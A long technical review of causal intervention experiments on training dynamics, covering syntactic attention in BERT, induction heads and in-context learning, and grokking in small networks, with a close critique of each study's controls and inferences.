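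The penalty certainly restricts more than grammar. A parser links the two words in "New York", so the penalty discourages attention between them. To fill in "York" after "New", a network needs to use the neighbouring word, but it doesn't need syntax. Grammatically related words are often close together, so suppressing attention between them also suppresses much useful attention to nearby words. The exclusion condition is therefore doubtful, because the penalty could lower both the loss and BLiMP performance by making nearby words harder to use.

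Chen and colleagues have two replies. The first is that they aimed the penalty as narrowly as they could at grammatical relations, so its effects should come from the network's representation of syntax or something closely associated with it. This claim is weaker than the one about necessity, and it assumes most of what the objection disputes.

Their other reply is better. When they changed the release time, the structure appeared earlier or later, and grammatical ability still improved only after it appeared. If the two were unrelated, I would not expect their timing to shift together. However, a more general change in how the network uses nearby words could determine the timing of both.

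The results of promotion support a third reply, which the paper does not make. Promoted networks had a much worse loss than suppressed ones (2.39 against 2.02) but a better BLiMP score (0.74 against 0.67). By 300,000 steps their BLiMP scores were 0.77 and 0.62, a gap of about three standard errors. The fall in BLiMP under suppression therefore has something to do with the kind of attention the experimenters penalised or rewarded, and is not just a symptom of a worse language model.

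That still doesn't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of distance, because promotion also rewards attention to nearby words. An experimenter could separate them by penalising attention between grammatically unrelated words that are as far apart as the related ones. If BLiMP scores fell by the same amount, grammar would not explain the drop.

The experiment measures the total effect of one penalty, which made BERT's predictions worse and probably its grammar too. It can't show how well BERT would handle grammar with neither the structure nor the rival strategy, because it didn't block the rival strategy. The structure looks at least partly replaceable, as class selectivity did in image classifiers.

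### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the suppression experiment, but others have found the structure again. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* treats its sudden appearance as one of two markers of an early transition in training. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of training data instead of the training time. They trained a smaller BERT from scratch on fixed sets of texts, with five runs. As the sets grew, the structure score rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes, and the loss changed abruptly with it.

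More data improves many things at once, so this can't show that the structure caused the improvement. Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of attention mathematically. With too little data and a weak regulariser, its heads came to differ only by fitting quirks of the training examples. So heads can look specialised without having learned anything that helps on new data.

There is better evidence that attention patterns can hold back learning in general. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models that suddenly learned tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance.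 But they chose the 16 heads because imposing their patterns helped most on that same task. The tasks also weren't tests of grammar.

The experimenters also intervened during training on an artificial task in which each output depends on three of 16 input digits. When they biased every attention head towards the correct digits, the network learned almost at once. This worked because they knew exactly where the network should attend. Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, which may be why rewarding grammatical attention helped BERT only at first.

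The evidence that syntactic attention affects behaviour is weaker for finished networks. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects. After "The flower by the bed is", the word "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, here "bed", when processing the verb. On a scale from 0 (the model treats the wrong noun as the subject) to 1 (it treats the right noun as the subject), the average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly got the subject right.

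The four heads didn't clearly matter more than other heads. In 12% of simulations, doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect on the choice between the two words. On a measure that used the model's predictions for every possible next word, the figure was 3.5%.

Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Other parts of GPT-2 may hold the same information, or the heads may have mattered earlier in training and become vestigial since, a possibility Chen and colleagues had raised. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public, so Timkey and Linzen propose repeating it on Pythia. That would show whether the heads had more influence earlier, but not whether the model needed them to learn grammar.

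## Induction heads and in-context learning

The copying mechanism that continues repeated phrases consists of two attention heads in different layers, and researchers call the second one an *induction head*. They disagree about whether induction heads explain the much broader ability to learn from examples in a prompt. To find out, they have examined checkpoints, run ablations on trained networks, and promoted, fixed and suppressed induction heads during training.

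### How the heads copy

Suppose a model has just read four tokens (words or word pieces), "violet crab sang violet":

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* records at each position which token came just before. The position of "crab" now carries the information "preceded by violet".
2. At the second "violet", the induction head searches for positions preceded by "violet" and attends to "crab".
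3. The induction head copies "crab" into the running record, which raises the logit of "crab" as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even nonsense, so researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average share of its attention on the token it should copy. A standard one-layer network cannot form induction heads, because step 2 needs the output of step 1.

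The term *in-context learning* has two meanings. One is *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Norway:", and the model continues with "Oslo" although its weights have not changed. The other is that a model predicts better the further it gets into a text. Researchers measure this with the *token-loss difference*, which is the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Induction heads should clearly help a model predict better later in a text, since there is more text to copy from. It is less obvious that they help with few-shot learning, because "Oslo" does not appear in the prompt.

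### The case for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. The paper measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference. Its hypothesis also covered heads that match a similar token instead of an identical one.

The first evidence was timing. In models with two or more layers, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. (A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

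This supports some link in models of all sizes, but not a particular causal direction. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. They also had as few as 15 checkpoints for the large models, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

They next changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing its search with a *key* at each position. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

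kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The mixed key already contains information about the previous token, so the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

This training-time intervention promotes the mechanism, and it supports the claim that induction heads help cause the improvement. It also counts against the rival explanation in one-layer models, because they have no layers to combine. But the exclusion condition is doubtful, because mixed keys give every head information about the previous token and could help with other kinds of pattern matching. Olsson and colleagues consider the experiment weak evidence about large models, where the change made less difference.

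In their third experiment, Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads after training. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, which is good evidence that these trained networks use them. The evidence is less conclusive for small models with MLP layers, because those layers may contribute to in-context learning in combination with the heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models.

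For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on correlation and analogy. Olsson and colleagues did find suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion weights, including a head that copied random sequences and also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence.

### Fixing parts of the circuit

Induction heads appear abruptly during training, which is puzzling because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by supplying parts of the circuit ready-made and letting the network learn the rest.

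The transformers had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, as in A 0 B 1 A, where the correct answer is 0. The labels were random in every example, so the network had to find the answer in the context. It soon learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, for 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

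Ablating any one second-layer head from the finished network made almost no difference, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Singh and colleagues also trained eight networks from the same initial weights, each with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer throughout training. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads are therefore unnecessary for the task but speed up learning, which ablating the finished network could not have shown.

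Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which several parts are useful only in combination. In its simplest version, the output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and the target is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers are 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If c is 1 and the others are still 0.1, it is about 0.1, and if only a is still 0.1, it is 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, and learning speeds up as they improve.

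To find the corresponding parts of an induction circuit, Singh and colleagues *clamped* some activations at ideal values throughout training, while gradients still reached the rest of the network. They kept only Head 3 active in the second layer.

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
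| Where one first-layer head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying | A drop lasting about 40% as long |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

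Singh and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from three parts that depend on one another: the first layer, the matching step and the copying step. When they increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn even with the other two parts clamped, although earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy. Matching took no longer. Increasing the number of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying. These are controlled direct effects of changing the data, because the experimenters held the other parts of the circuit at set values.

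They also tried correcting one part at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, which requires no retraining. The loss still fell abruptly when they corrected the matching step this way, whereas it fell smoothly when they clamped that step throughout training. In ordinary training, the copying step gets little useful feedback until matching works, and correcting the match at a checkpoint does not make up for the training that the copying step has missed.

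Clamps can have side effects too. When Singh and colleagues made one first-layer head always attend to the previous token, the speed of learning hardly changed, and clamping most larger sets of heads gave similar results. But learning became much slower when they clamped all eight first-layer heads. A clamp that only supplied part of the circuit should not have slowed learning.

The likely reason is that the first layer must do more than attend to the previous token. In the finished network, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Removing the other five lowered accuracy to 34%, even when Singh and colleagues kept the second layer's attention pattern unchanged. When they instead preserved the information that the second layer copies, accuracy stayed at 99%. The five heads therefore help prepare what the second layer copies, and they cannot do this if a clamp forces them all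 to attend to the previous token. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it further.

The effect of supplying a ready-made part also depends on how the experimenter supplies it. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer at weights from finished networks, all of which had working previous-token heads. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a network with the same seed. "Training with a perfect first layer" can therefore refer to several treatments with different effects, so they clamped activations instead of weights.

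### What finished models use for few-shot learning

In Singh and colleagues' task, the prompt contains the answer, unlike in the capital cities example. For tasks like naming capitals, researchers had already found *function-vector heads*, whose combined output represents the task. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks.

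Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of these heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

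In models with more than 345 million weights, however, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. So Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads drive the token-loss difference, at least in small models, even if they are wrong about few-shot learning.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by how much they helped a model give correct few-shot answers, but identified induction heads by where they attend. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are likely to matter for few-shot accuracy. Chance cannot explain the result, though, because Yin and Steinhardt tested the ablations on different tasks from those they used to score the heads.

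Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a similar division within copying. Some heads copy one token at a time, while others, which they call *concept induction heads*, carry the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 of these heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. Ablating concept induction heads damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

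This evidence doesn't show that models could have learned these abilities without induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head started as a function-vector head.

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the other mechanism. If so, few-shot learning would depend on induction temporarily, and ablating it from a finished model would wrongly suggest that it had never mattered. They consider another explanation, in which these heads perform several functions and their induction scores fall as the other functions develop. They propose removing induction heads during training to test the stepping-stone idea.

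### Three failed attempts to suppress copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt had proposed. They tried three methods that failed before finding one that worked.

They first penalized the average prefix-matching score of all heads, measured on random repeated sequences. The network learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it to copy ordinary text.

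They then measured the penalty on the training text itself. This time the score fell on both ordinary and random text, but the network could still repeat random tokens. It had learned to attend one position further along, to "sang" instead of "crab" in "violet crab sang violet". The position of "sang" can still supply the word "crab", presumably because a previous-token head has recorded it there.

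The network had compensated with a slight variation on the same mechanism. An experimenter who checked only the prefix-matching score would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism had gone and that copying did not need it. The BERT experiment may have a similar problem, because its penalty also applied to attention between particular pairs of words. The suppressed networks might have picked up some of the same grammatical information from a neighbouring position.

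In the third attempt, a dynamic schedule, Şahin and colleagues reset a head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's records for those heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose. Copying still reduced the loss on the training text, so gradient descent kept rebuilding the heads.

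This is an example of treatment-confounder feedback, because a head's score determines whether the program resets it, and the reset affects the later scores of that head and the others. Comparing runs by their number of resets would therefore be misleading, since runs more likely to form induction heads would trigger more resets. The threefold increase avoids this problem because it comes from comparing training under the whole rule with ordinary training.

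### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues' successful method, HAPAX, changes what training rewards. (The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.) The training program ignores the model's loss on a token if the same pair of tokens, that token and the one before it, has already occurred in the text. Take this example:

the crab ate the crab and the snail

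The program ignores the model's prediction of the second "crab", because "the crab" has occurred before. It still counts all the other predictions, and the model still reads the whole text.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion weights for 19,900 steps, one with HAPAX and one normally. HAPAX ignored 31.7% of the tokens. To check whether any effect on copying came just from training on fewer tokens, they also trained a model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

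| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Removing a third of the training signal therefore barely affected copying unless the removed tokens were the ones predictable by copying. The experiments on selective neurons and BERT lacked this kind of control.

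Induction heads also developed differently with HAPAX. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose gradually.

HAPAX did not remove copying completely. Şahin and colleagues report that, at the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. Unless the ordinary model had become much worse since step 5,000, HAPAX's accuracy was about 30%, so some of the ability probably returned.

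### Few-shot learning without the abrupt transition

Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that do not require copying the answer, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb. Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that kept the correct answer out of the examples. They repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion weights.

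| Model and test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, standard test | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion weights, answer kept out | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion weights, standard test | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion weights, answer kept out | 18.4% | 30.3% |

On the version that kept the answer out of the prompt, both 1-billion-parameter models began to improve at about the same time. HAPAX therefore preserved few-shot ability without delaying it, though the ability was modest in both models. On many translation tasks, neither got more than 10% right. On tasks where the answer is in the prompt, HAPAX usually did much worse than ordinary training. For example, the HAPAX model chose the first of three listed items 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinarily trained model.

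With HAPAX, the abrupt change in the token-loss difference also disappeared, and this measure got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden rise. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore probably reflects copying in particular, which would explain why it coincides with the appearance of heads that copy.

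### Does HAPAX improve few-shot learning?

When Şahin and colleagues kept the answer out of the examples, HAPAX beat ordinary training by 7 points in the smaller models and 12 in the larger ones. This doesn't mean that HAPAX made the models better at learning from examples, because its masking rule also trains them against copying. The rule penalizes copying when it is wrong but doesn't reward it when it is right. In the crab example, copying would correctly predict the second "crab", which the program ignores. It would wrongly predict "ate" after the second "crab" and "crab" after the third "the", and the program counts both of those predictions.

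This training encourages a model to avoid tokens that followed the same word earlier in the text. That helps on a test whose examples never contain the right answer. When the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, all five examples in such a test have the label that is wrong for the text being judged. The larger HAPAX model scored 87% on this version but only 29% on the standard one, where the right label could appear. It seems to have avoided labels that had already appeared in the examples.

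Translation and word-form tasks give a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely appear among the examples and the two versions of the test give nearly identical scores. HAPAX did better on these too. Among the smaller models, it scored 6.1% against 4.3% on translation, and 40% against 30% on a group of past-tense, plural, synonym and antonym tasks. So the conclusion that few-shot learning survives doesn't depend on the favourable test.

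The pressure against copying might also explain why some induction-like attention remains. A head that attends to the token that copying would predict can lower that token's probability. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did this, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues suggest as another reason that some heads are biased towards the pattern before training. They took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from training step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads with the highest final scores under HAPAX were among those that responded to the inserted output.

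### What the experiment leaves open

These results show that few-shot learning doesn't require the abrupt transition. One network that learns without it is enough to show this. The main comparison used one seed, but two more pairs of runs, with different seeds, numerical precision and hardware, showed the same pattern. In these pairs, eight and nine heads passed the 80% mark in the ordinary runs, compared with one and two under HAPAX. Few-shot accuracy again began to rise at about the same time in both conditions.

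One main seed is not enough to estimate the average effect of HAPAX. The standard test gives a difference of −1.1 points, but the reported margins of 0.5 points on each score reflect only the variation from the choice of test questions, and another seed could give a different difference.

The results also don't rule out a role for induction heads in few-shot learning. One strong induction head survived, along with some ability to copy, and a little induction might be enough to help the other mechanisms develop. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX and still mattered for few-shot accuracy, so they do not depend on the usual burst of induction heads. But induction heads might not need to form in a burst to serve as the stepping stone to function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt propose.

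Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis also included heads that match similar tokens, but the standard version of HAPAX ignores only exact repeats. Concept induction heads developed about as strongly with HAPAX as without it. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that ignored approximate repeats. It reduced copying further, but few-shot accuracy on the standard test fell to 10.9%. Approximate matching may matter for few-shot learning, but the drop could equally be the result of ignoring 52.5% of the tokens, many of which had nothing to do with copying. Training a model with the same share of tokens ignored at random would help to separate these explanations.

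Even complete suppression would measure a total effect, which includes the effect of whatever the network learned instead. Ablating the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, whereas HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually as more of these heads were ablated. So ordinary models may well rely on the circuit for tasks that HAPAX models learn to do in another way.

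### Adjusting the strength of the reward

HAPAX either includes a token in the training loss or leaves it out, whereas Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, varied the weight of selected tokens to strengthen or weaken induction heads. They used a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs, and trained four models at each setting.

They chose the tokens by measuring *susceptibility*, which is how much an internal component would respond if a particular token counted for slightly more in training:

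χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

To estimate it, they sample many small variations of a trained network's weights. For each variation, φ measures how much changing one attention head's weights raises the average loss, ℓ is the loss on the given token, and L is the average loss. The covariance measures whether φ and the token's relative loss tend to rise and fall together across these variations.

With a table of susceptibilities for every head and token, Wang and Murfet can work backwards from a desired internal change to the change in the data that should produce it:

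change in data = χ⁺ × desired internal change

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table, the closest thing to an inverse for a table that is not square. For the induction circuit, the tokens to adjust are mostly ones that complete a repeated phrase.

| Weight of the selected tokens | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
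| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly, and often three of them |

The effect runs in both directions and grows with the weight, so it is unlikely to be just general damage from altering the data. But Wang and Murfet did not measure few-shot learning, so the experiment shows what produces induction heads, not what they are needed for.

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a network learns. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. All the training strings were either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify every one correctly by counting. To find out which rule the networks had learned, they tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". Networks trained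 on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on this test.

They then added training strings designed to make one of the solutions more complex, meaning that fewer variations of its weights would work equally well. Theory predicts that training favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. Strings meant to make nesting more complex lowered the average accuracy to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count instead. Strings meant to make counting more complex raised the average to about 50%.

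The second set of strings changed behaviour in the direction Wang and Murfet predicted, but their explanation was wrong. They had expected the counting solution to become more complex. When they measured complexity, both solutions had become simpler, nesting much more so than counting. They discovered the error only because they measured the mediator, complexity, separately from the outcome.

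## Disturbing representations and gradients in small networks

Small networks train quickly enough that an experimenter can run a separate control for each suspected side effect of an intervention. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained 95 small networks on one consumer graphics card in about five and a half hours.

Many of these experiments study *grokking*, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In the usual task, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. It trains on perhaps a fifth of the 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the rest. It gets every training sum right within a few hundred steps, but does no better than chance on the other sums for thousands more steps. Then its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

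Researchers know roughly how the finished network does this. It places the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, and adds the angles. They disagree about why the network takes so long to generalise. One explanation is that memorising makes the weights large, and the network generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them. The other is that structured representations, such as the circles, take a long time to form. The weights shrink and the circles form over the same period, so researchers can't tell from checkpoints of undisturbed runs which explanation is right.

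### Holding the weights at a fixed size

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation by clamping the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). After each step, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor to keep the norm at a chosen value. They compared the chosen values with the norm at which ordinary runs generalise, using 16 seeds for each.

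The networks generalised at every norm tested, so no particular norm is necessary, but they took much longer at higher norms. The median time to generalise was 1,492 steps with the norm held 15% below its usual value, 4,077 at the usual value, 13,426 at 15% above and 27,925 at 30% above.

The last figure shows why the length of follow-up matters. At the standard learning rate, none of the 16 runs with the norm 30% too high generalised before step 20,000, but at least 12 had generalised by step 30,000. In an earlier report, the researchers had stopped training at step 20,000 and concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation. Medical statisticians call a patient who is still alive at the end of a study *censored*, because the time of death is unknown but must be later. A network that has not generalised when training stops is also censored.

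Clamping the norm also affects the size of the logits. Larger weights produce larger logits, which make the network's predictions overconfident and weaken the gradient. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of weight size from that of logit size by dividing the logits by a fixed number before calculating the loss. In one version of the task, raising the norm by 15% delayed generalisation from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Returning the logits to their usual size while keeping the norm high removed 83% of the extra delay. In a second version, it removed 89%. Most of the apparent effect of weight size was therefore an effect of logit size, at least with the usual classification loss.

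Truong also checked whether constant rescaling slows learning by itself. From the same saved state, Truong trained two branches, clamping the norm at its current value in one and 15% higher in the other. The first took 7,200 further steps to generalise and the second took 24,162. Both branches were rescaled at every step, so rescaling itself can't explain the difference.

### Mixing representations

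*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, from April 2026, tests an explanation based on representations. Its measure describes how widely a network's activations spread. The researchers ran 512 sums through a network and recorded the 128 activations just before the output layer. They then found the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary, and the share pₖ of the total variance that lies along each one. The *normalised spectral entropy* is

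H̃ = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 128

The entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. In ordinary runs, it fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time the network generalised, which is equivalent to going from about 44 equally strong directions to 19.

The paper reports that entropy fell below a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs. This can't be right, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Entropy was still falling, so a run that generalised at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609. The reported lead of 1,020 steps is for a different event, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 over five measurements.

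To interfere with the fall in entropy, the researchers blended each example's representation z with that of the next example in the batch:

z̃ᵢ = 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zᵢ₊₁

The training loss was the average of the losses on the original and the blend, so the network also had to answer each sum from a blend that was one-tenth another sum's activations. In another version, the researchers kept the mixing but rescaled the weights so that their norm followed that of ordinary runs.

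| Condition | Runs that generalised by step 50,000 | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with the weight norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The paper gives the delays as 5,020 and 8,304 steps, although the averages for mixing alone imply 5,060 rather than 5,020. The evidence for the first delay is modest (one-sided p = 0.044, or about 0.09 two-sided). The evidence for the second is much stronger (p = 0.00005), and that delay is probably an underestimate, since the average appears to leave out the two censored runs. Counting them as finishing at step 50,000 would raise the average to about 24,500.

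The norm-matched version makes it unlikely that mixing delays generalisation only by changing the size of the weights. The paper goes further and concludes that the fall in entropy is the main driver. But no group had rescaling alone, so rescaling may have caused some of the longer delay. Matching the norm also controls for little if the network has layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales activations. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation largely breaks the link between the total norm and what a network computes, and Howe left it out for this reason.

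A more basic problem is that mixing doesn't directly change the entropy. If neighbouring examples in a batch are unrelated, blending them multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares pₖ and H̃ stay the same. Mixing can therefore affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns, and it may change many other things too.

According to one of the paper's figure captions, mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold. Yet all ten of these networks generalised, so crossing the threshold can't be necessary for generalisation. It isn't sufficient either, because in a network without attention, entropy fell to 0.15 and test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

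### Does a causal claim need control of everything?

The researchers call their evidence "interventional" instead of "causal" because of unmeasured side effects. They list altered gradients, altered optimiser averages and a possible interaction with the step that turns attention scores into proportions. They think a fully causal claim would require randomised changes to entropy "with explicit control of all training-dynamical covariates".

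This standard is partly too strict and partly misdirected. The researchers decided in advance which runs would get mixing, so, apart from chance variation, mixing caused the delay of about 5,000 steps. They have not yet proven that mixing works through entropy.

Controlling every covariate would not prove the causal claim. The theory of sequential treatments requires adjusting only for variables that influence both treatment and outcome, and here no feature of a run influenced its treatment. The paper calls the side effects "plausible confounders", but mixing itself alters the gradients, so the altered gradients are possible mediators of its effect rather than confounders.

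Holding a mediator fixed changes the estimand from a total effect to a direct effect. This can be useful. The norm-matched version, for example, measures how much delay remains when mixing can't change the total norm. But holding everything fixed would make the comparison uninformative. If an experimenter gave a mixed run the same gradients and optimiser averages as an ordinary run, every update would be identical, so the two networks would generalise at the same step whether or not entropy mattered.

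A better test would change entropy in several unrelated ways and check whether equal changes produce similar delays. It would also need disturbances of similar size that don't change entropy. If the delay tracked entropy in all of these cases, side effects of any one method would be unlikely to explain it.

### Imposing a structure on the representations

Howe's experiment comes closer to this design. An extra loss pulled together the representations of sums in the same group and pushed the others apart. The groups contained sums with the same answer, sums whose two numbers had the same difference, or sums assigned at random. All three groupings used the same form of loss, the same strengths and the same distribution of group sizes. This is much like the placebo penalty suggested earlier for class-selective neurons.

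| Extra loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same answer | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| None, but with the weight norms of same-answer runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for the task, but a network can do it with the same circles by subtracting angles instead of adding them. It can learn random groups only by memorising them. The contrast between 14 of 15 and 0 of 20 is strong evidence that the content of the grouping matters, not just the presence of an extra loss.

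The comparison with random groups doesn't show that the right structure helps, because random groups give the network an extra task that may get in its way. Compared with ordinary training, grouping by answer made generalisation somewhat less reliable, though that difference could be chance. At the strongest setting, the median run took 0.80 times as long as ordinary training from the same seed, but at the two weaker settings it took about 1.2 times as long.

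The extra loss also doubled or tripled the weight norm, so Howe included the last row of the table. Those 15 runs show that the larger norm alone doesn't help. They may show a very long delay instead of prevention, since their norms were far higher than any Truong and colleagues tested.

Howe then combined grouping by answer with a clamp that held the norm down. All ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6-fold over ordinary training. Howe presents this as the benefit of the structure once its side effect is removed, but the comparison has no runs that used the clamp without the extra loss. In a similar one-layer network, Truong and colleagues cut the median time to generalise from 6,608 steps to 718 just by clamping the norm 15% below its usual value. The clamp alone might therefore explain most of Howe's speed-up.

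### Removing directions from the gradient

An experimenter can also restrict how the weights change. Honarvar (2026) did this in *Mode Dynamics* with a one-layer transformer of 13,472 weights. The network's task was to complete a repeated pair of tokens in a short sequence. Induction heads do this too, but a one-layer network must do it another way.

Honarvar first trained a network normally for 10,000 steps, saving its weights every ten steps. A standard matrix decomposition (the singular value decomposition) turned the 1,000 recorded changes into a set of perpendicular directions, or *modes*. Each mode is a pattern in which many weights move together. Honarvar ranked the modes by how much they had changed the network's outputs, then restarted training from the same initial weights with the top modes removed from every gradient:

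g ← g − UUᵀg

Here g is the gradient, and the columns of U are the removed directions, each of length 1. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the gradient (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The weights can then never move along the removed direction.

One control removed modes along which the original run had moved a similar distance, but with less effect on its outputs. The other shuffled the top modes' entries within each weight matrix and randomly flipped their signs, so that each mode kept its length but moved a different combination of weights. The table shows accuracy on 216 sequences held out from training, averaged over five seeds.

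| Modes removed | Step 7,000: one | Three | Five | Step 10,000: one | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 48.3% |
| Similar movement | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 98.0% |
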